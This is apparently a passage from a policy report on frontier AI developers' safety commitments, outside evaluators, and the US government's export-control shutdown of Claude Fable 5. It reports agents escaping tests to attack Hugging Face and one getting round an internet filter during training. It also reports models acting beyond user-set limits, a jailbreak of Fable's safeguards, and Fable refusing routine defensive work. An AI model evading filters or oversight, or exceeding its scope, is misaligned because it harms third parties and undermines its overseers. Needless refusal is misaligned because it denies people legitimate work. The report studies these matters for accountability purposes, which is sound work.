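| What happens if the company fails? | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would give outsiders almost no information, since the company could fail it and announce only that it had taken place. More ambitious reviews could constrain a developer, because failing one might delay a launch.

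Outside reviews would also cost more and expose more secrets. Reviewers charge for their time, managers and lawyers have to supervise them, and small developers may struggle to pay. A careless or dishonest reviewer could leak information that helps someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest limiting what each reviewer can see, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in secure rooms. Banks and cloud companies already let in outside security reviewers with similar precautions.

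Staff may still hide problems from a reviewer, and a poor review could falsely reassure the public. The reviewer also has little to check where a framework uses discretionary wording such as "may consider". Homewood and colleagues leave the adequacy of the framework to a separate kind of review, so a company that scored low in the SaferAI study could still pass this one.

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues named two companies that had promised to commission a compliance review, Anthropic and G42, but no company that had completed one. Some of the researchers are from SaferAI and some are from METR. They list METR among the groups that could carry out such reviews, so it could gain work if companies adopted their proposal.

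Outside scrutiny grew in autumn 2026, but much of it assesses risks rather than whether companies keep their promises. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. These assessments could reveal more about danger than a compliance review would, but none of the announced tasks involves checking whether OpenAI followed its safety framework.

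The companies also keep considerable control over their outside evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared to offer much more restricted access than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which works inside the company, and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

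Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) cites an October Reuters report that the two companies had tried to control what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cutting material as a way to protect confidential information. Readers could judge such cuts better if evaluators were free to say what kind of material was removed.

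The auditors the White House Accord's signatories agreed to hire will come closer to the proposal, because they are to assess whether internal controls work as intended. Some members of Congress want a firmer arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two pending bills, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, that would rely on independent verification organisations and let the government block dangerous models. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

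## What developers did when keeping a promise was costly

Between spring 2025 and the end of 2026, several developers' safety promises conflicted with other goals, such as staying ahead of a close competitor, releasing a nearly finished product or preparing for a stock market listing. Four things could have influenced what they did: a promise to a government, the company's own policy, the risk of a lawsuit or fine, and public alarm.

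### Google's late safety report

In the 2023 White House commitments, Google promised to publish a report on each significant new model covered by the commitments. In Seoul it also promised to be open about how outsiders, including governments, helped assess its models. To inform the public about Gemini 2.5 Pro in time, Google would have had to finish its report sooner or delay the launch. It released the model in March 2025 and published the first report about three weeks later.

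Google's reason was that the release was "experimental". In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, Time magazine reported. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its reports on a fixed timetable and to name each model's external testers. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It had some basis for saying this, because neither promise set a deadline for the report, but a safety report is much less useful to people who have already been using the model for three weeks.

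The promises to governments didn't delay this launch, and no law then required a report. Public attention may have led Google to publish the report sooner, since it appeared a week after journalists at Fortune had asked the company about testing, but Google could already have been writing it.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI loosened a promise before any known conflict had tested it. Its Preparedness Framework requires certain safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it may adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger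 than the other developer's.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get detailed help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI would prevent little harm and would lose it some paying customers.

This reasoning becomes dangerous if several companies use it. Suppose one developer releases a model that blocks 50% of dangerous requests, and a second responds by lowering its own standard from 99% to 90%. A third can then point to two weaker rivals, and its own reduction will add even less to the total risk. Each reduction might pass OpenAI's test, but together they would leave criminals with three poorly protected models instead of one. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but in this example blocking 51% would be enough.

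OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so there should be a public record if it uses the clause. The clause shows only that OpenAI expected its safeguards to be harder to justify once a rival had dropped its own.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic made a promise that would be far more expensive to keep. It said it would pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with their abilities. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

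Anthropic argued that a careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because its rivals would continue, the least careful of them would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Models that treat AI development as a race support part of this argument, because in them a safe developer loses to an unsafe one.

The objection is that a promise to pause was supposed to matter precisely when developers were competing. A company far ahead of its rivals risks little by waiting, whether or not it has promised to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that significant leads will be uncommon.

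Anthropic had made a similar promise in Seoul but rewrote its policy anyway. Commercial pressure is the best explanation, and Anthropic more or less gave it as the reason, though it presented the problem as one of safety rather than revenue. Weeks later, however, the company kept an expensive restriction, accepting the Pentagon's supply chain designation rather than loosening its limits on autonomous weapons.

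### Measuring a threshold of two

Anthropic's revised policy still contains warning thresholds, but whether a model has crossed one can depend heavily on who does the measuring. A model crosses one of these thresholds when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

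Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, but nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish that from 2.

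METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models, and notes that it is compatible with the company's judgment a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below the threshold.

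Three pressures, none of them a promise to a government, may have led Anthropic to announce the crossing when it did. Its models were improving, METR had just published its doubts, and the company was nine days from selling shares under a law that punishes misleading statements to investors. Legal exposure probably explains at least why the announcement appeared in a prospectus.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

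Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved partners in April 2026, although no published agreement with a government required it to. Anthropic's own policy and the Seoul commitments required the company to keep severe risks under control, but neither required a partner-only release.

Anthropic gave up time in which it could have sold its best model to everyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay on the company, reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei has a stake in this claim and made it months afterwards. But the restricted release is not in dispute, and customers outside the programme couldn't buy the model.

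Anthropic's reason for restricting the launch of Mythos was to give defenders a head start. A restricted launch also shows how powerful a model is, so the company may have recovered some of the cost through publicity and later sales. Anthropic's own judgement of the danger fits the sequence of events best, whereas public alarm is a poor explanation because officials became alarmed after Anthropic unveiled the model. The company would also have had reason to worry about its liability if customers had used Mythos to break into a bank, and the public record doesn't show how much the decision came from that worry and how much from concern for safety.

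### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. On August 7 the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On August 18 it disclosed that it had also halted, for two weeks, reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

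OpenAI's policy explains these pauses better than most of the other episodes. Once a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, so a company that followed it would have had to stop work that lacked them. But the Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed OpenAI and harmed another business, which gave OpenAI reasons to stop regardless of the policy. Separating the policy's effect from the attack's would require a case in which a model reached the Critical level without an incident.

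Anthropic also paused work that month. In an August 31 post, it reported that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. It had recently admitted that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The pause looks like a response to failures the company had already found, and any careful company would want to understand such a failure before repeating the test.

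OpenAI went further in September. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. The news agency linked the pause to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

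By then the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating AI companies for weeks, and a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was under way. Another escape would have been very damaging for OpenAI in both. Legal exposure and public alarm therefore explain the September pause at least as well as the company's policy does. Officials had also used existing powers against a developer that summer, when they suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. No term in the published agreements between OpenAI and the government testing bodies would have required the pause.

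### GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days later, on September 28, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its users set.

This case has two of the features of good evidence of constraint: a release plan from before the decision and a visible loss. But it isn't evidence that cooperation with government mattered, because the tests were OpenAI's own. The company also had a commercial reason to wait. Businesses give agents access to their files and accounts, and an agent that exceeds its instructions could deter the customers OpenAI hoped to win. With an investigation in progress, the same fault could also have led to a lawsuit.

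OpenAI had released the original Astra on September 3, even though UK AISI had seen it attack targets outside its assignment in simulations. Either GPT-6.1 behaved worse, or OpenAI had become less willing to accept similar behaviour after the events of September. If the second explanation is right, public alarm and legal exposure changed the decision. Outsiders can't tell which is right because the company hasn't published comparable results for the two models.

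### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The essay followed one from September that had called on the whole industry to slow down. The delay runs from November to January, at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

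Anthropic is using the delay for work that also costs money. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related projects and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and built separate, highly restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

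If the nearest competitor is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. But starting six weeks late doesn't have to delay sales by that long, because researchers can prepare data and plan experiments in the meantime, and the company can use the idle chips to train or run other models. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models on November 9, during the delay, though the company is also holding back the general release of some newer ones until its misuse classifiers improve.

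Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. But the same essay cites Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, in which the company had already told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did change its schedule.

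Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. This is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forced some funds to buy it.

Others said the delay was far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

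Anthropic went beyond its promises when it delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals. In February it had removed its unconditional pledge to pause, and in September the only commitment it made on its own was to use outside evaluators, leaving the pace of development to be coordinated with rivals. The company's own judgement seems the best explanation for the delay, though public alarm may have contributed. Developers can evidently make sacrifices they haven't promised, so it is hard to attribute the sacrifices they do make to their promises.

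Amodei also announced that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety research, and many could count as either kind. Better tools for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make it both safer and more capable.

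### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

On September 12, Amodei had promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. Keeping such a promise can harm a company, because evaluators may learn how it trains its models or find problems that regulators, customers or people suing it would like to know about.

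By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers may not access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

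METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company being able to veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

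CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with only METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's work with Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, was still at an early stage.

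For its November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied private data to see how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what was withheld but can't check the reasoning.

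Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, but it would also suit a company that wanted to protect its lead. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he added that this project had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. As of early December, METR was not known to have published a report under the embedded arrangement itself.

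Still, Anthropic let an outsider announce that it was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The announcement came two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. The timing suggests that the company wasn't seeking only flattering reviews.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI moved more slowly and promised less access. On September 22, it set out principles for outside assessors, including that companies should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, it announced agreements with four groups (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

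| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Known length | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with six staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
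| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Undisclosed | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

This is much less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides any request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees.

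Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. They can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo would have to find the evidence elsewhere or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that.

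In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the one METR proposed.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but any evaluator would be less useful if employees were afraid to talk to it, whatever its contract allowed.

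OpenAI told the critics that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027. Because OpenAI calls this a first phase, Altman's promise is more fairly described as unfulfilled than as broken. But OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the September promise and, as Mowshowitz points out, presented the programme as support for the weaker White House Accord.

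Legal exposure may have discouraged OpenAI from being open with assessors. The company was facing a federal investigation and suits from several states, so anything an employee told an assessor might later help an opponent in court. That would explain why OpenAI insists on confirming what employees tell assessors, although it hasn't given this as its reason.

### The Accord's auditors and board committees

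The White House Accord calls for each signatory to have an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The deadlines are December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027, so no company had missed one by early December. On December 3, Trump administration officials met with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which represented xAI's AI business, to discuss progress.

| Signatory | Outside auditor or evaluator by early December | Independent board committee |
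|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR working inside the company; Accenture named | No review of compliance with the Accord announced |
| OpenAI | Agreements with four assessors | A safety committee already exists; no review of compliance with the Accord announced |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | None known | None known |

It is debatable whether the existing evaluators satisfy the Accord. In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", which suggests continuing work on each company's controls. Transluce is unpaid and will spend six weeks on one set of tests. Apollo's work is closer to what the Accord describes, since it will examine whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect a model working against the company.

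The Accord also leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who audits the AI auditors and called this part of the deal a "giant loophole" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would probably gain from stricter rules.

OpenAI may find it easy to meet the Accord's call for a board committee. Its nonprofit foundation already has a Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If that committee counts, OpenAI could meet this part of the Accord by adding an item to the committee's agenda.

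The Accord has no penalty of its own. However, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. A signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could therefore face a deception case from an official who helps oversee federal AI policy, while one that openly failed to hire an auditor would risk only embarrassment.

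### Promises kept in silence

All these episodes became public because a company announced a sacrifice, changed a document or suffered an incident. When a company keeps a promise without any of these happening, the public doesn't learn what it gave up. For example, a product team might want to launch in May but spend two months improving a classifier after safety staff point to the company's framework. The public would see the July launch but not know it had been delayed.

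The record can therefore mislead badly about how often companies keep their word. If ten promises became costly and companies quietly kept eight and publicly broke two, every case in the newspapers would be a broken promise. The record can also make companies look more reliable than they are, because they like to publicise their sacrifices, especially when they are about to sell shares, and they conceal breaches when they can.

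The cases can show only what is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened promises that would have put them at a competitive disadvantage, and both later accepted a delay or gave up a product when no known agreement with a government required it. Most of those sacrifices followed an incident or the company's own assessment of a danger. This pattern is evidence that the published promises to governments were not a major cause of the sacrifices, but it can't rule out the influence of private advice from CAISI or UK AISI that neither side has disclosed.

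Better evidence would come from inside the companies. California's suit could force OpenAI to produce documents about past launch decisions, and prospectuses have already revealed one delay. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information in early 2027 about how test results affect its decisions to release models. If Transluce can publish what it learns, outsiders may learn of a launch that a safety test changed.

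## How the US government has used, limited and overridden the arrangements

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models that American and British officials had helped to test before launch. The order was based on export-control law, not on any agreement with the company. Over the following months, US officials asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, and the White House took closer control of CAISI.

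### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on sale to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that look for flaws in their own software. Officials were already uneasy about who could use such models. In the spring, the White House had objected to a plan to give 70 companies access to the first Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Unauthorised users in a private online forum had gained access to that model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

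Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release and that officials didn't object.

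On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

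The two sides disagree about the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that he refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes Sacks as saying that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". On either account, officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and Anthropic kept the models running until it had a legal order.

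The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Nolan calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

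### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit, and all eight could.

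Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still obtains nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got through only to requests within the margin and unlocked routine defensive work.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described it as odd that the administration acted because of abilities that existing models already had.

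The comparison with other models is good evidence that what Fable did for Amazon was ordinary, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because testing the bypass on easy flaws doesn't show how much the model would help with hard ones. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it had a lot to lose from any other conclusion.

Officials have only outlined their reasons. One told Axios that other models don't surpass the level Mythos set and so don't pose the same risk, which would explain why the government ignored similar answers from weaker models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named CAISI as the part of the department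 that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Semafor's sources mentioned a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish its basis, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Ten days after the order, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivalled Mythos's abilities but met much less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). This counts against the claim that Mythos's abilities were unique, though the comparison leaves out how well each company protected its model and whom it allowed to use it. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness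 about security. Sacks denied any link between the order and the Pentagon dispute, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

### A new use of export-control law

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a statute that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

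According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also counted remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it had none. Although the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, the letter applied to every foreign person.

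Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make major policy in private letters to single companies. Members of Congress had already questioned the new use of these powers on June 18, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

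The June 2 order ruled out licence requirements only under its section on frontier models, and ten days later officials imposed one under other laws.

### The new classifier and the return of the models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 26, when he let a set of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable stayed off the market. In his letter to Anthropic, he mentioned "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider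 access.

In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government, Amazon and other partners to review the report, and had trained a classifier to block the behaviour it described. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once if the classifier blocks 99% of attempts, and about a 10% chance if it blocks 99.9%. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also monitors for misuse in other ways. Both figures cover only the technique in Amazon's report, not variations on it.

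Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's findings give little support to the shutdown, because they covered the safeguards Fable had at launch. But the findings are public only through Anthropic's account, and by then the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Security specialists had already complained that Fable refused routine defensive work.

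Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, in describing the joint safeguard work of 2025, said it had adopted a stricter classifier because officials wanted one. The Fable case comes much closer to that. Anthropic considered the blocked behaviour routine and would lose some customers' goodwill by blocking more of it, but it did so while the government was keeping Anthropic's best model off the market. Anthropic might have patched the reported technique anyway, since developers usually fix the jailbreaks they learn about, but probably with less urgency and perhaps with fewer false alarms. Pressure from officials is therefore a good explanation for how strict the new safeguard was. Whether it made anyone safer depends on how much the jailbreak could have revealed, which remains unsettled.

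Anthropic also made new promises, some of which continued earlier cooperation. It promised to give the government early access to both its models and its safeguards when a model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to work beside the evaluators. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research and create teams to work on shared priorities. The promises have no deadlines, and Anthropic published them on the day the controls ended, when it still needed the government's agreement to give more partners access to Mythos.

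### What the earlier testing was worth to Anthropic

Anthropic had taken most of the steps expected of a developer under a voluntary system. It let two governments test Fable and says it gave notice of the launch. This didn't protect it from an order three days after release, because neither the testing nor the officials' silence amounted to permission. A developer with a licence can at least cite the approval if officials change their minds.

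The order also shows a limit of testing before release. Thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, but two days after the launch Amazon reported a narrower one. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected such jailbreaks and that perfect resistance was probably impossible. In its June 12 statement, it argued that no frontier developer could release anything new if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. Officials therefore need a way to decide which failures justify a recall, even after thorough testing.

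Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Under the current proposal, they would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. The scale could make recalls more predictable, but the companies drafting it would benefit if it rated most jailbreaks as minor.

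Going 19 days without its leading public model was a visible loss for Anthropic, which had plainly planned to keep selling it. This is one of the clearest cases of a government changing what a developer did, but the law caused the change, after the voluntary request to withdraw the model had failed.

### Cooperation under threat

On June 26, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models, at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Mayer Brown, without naming the company, quotes its explanation that the limit was a "short-term step" taken at the government's request. OpenAI expected to make the models more broadly available within weeks. No order required the limit, but two weeks earlier officials had shut down a competitor's models after a similar request, so OpenAI had good reason to expect consequences if it refused.

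Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats both episodes as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control" by an administration that generally favours deregulation. Kessler made the threat almost explicit in July, when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the route in the June order. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". These remarks are the best support for the view that the arrangement is voluntary in name only.

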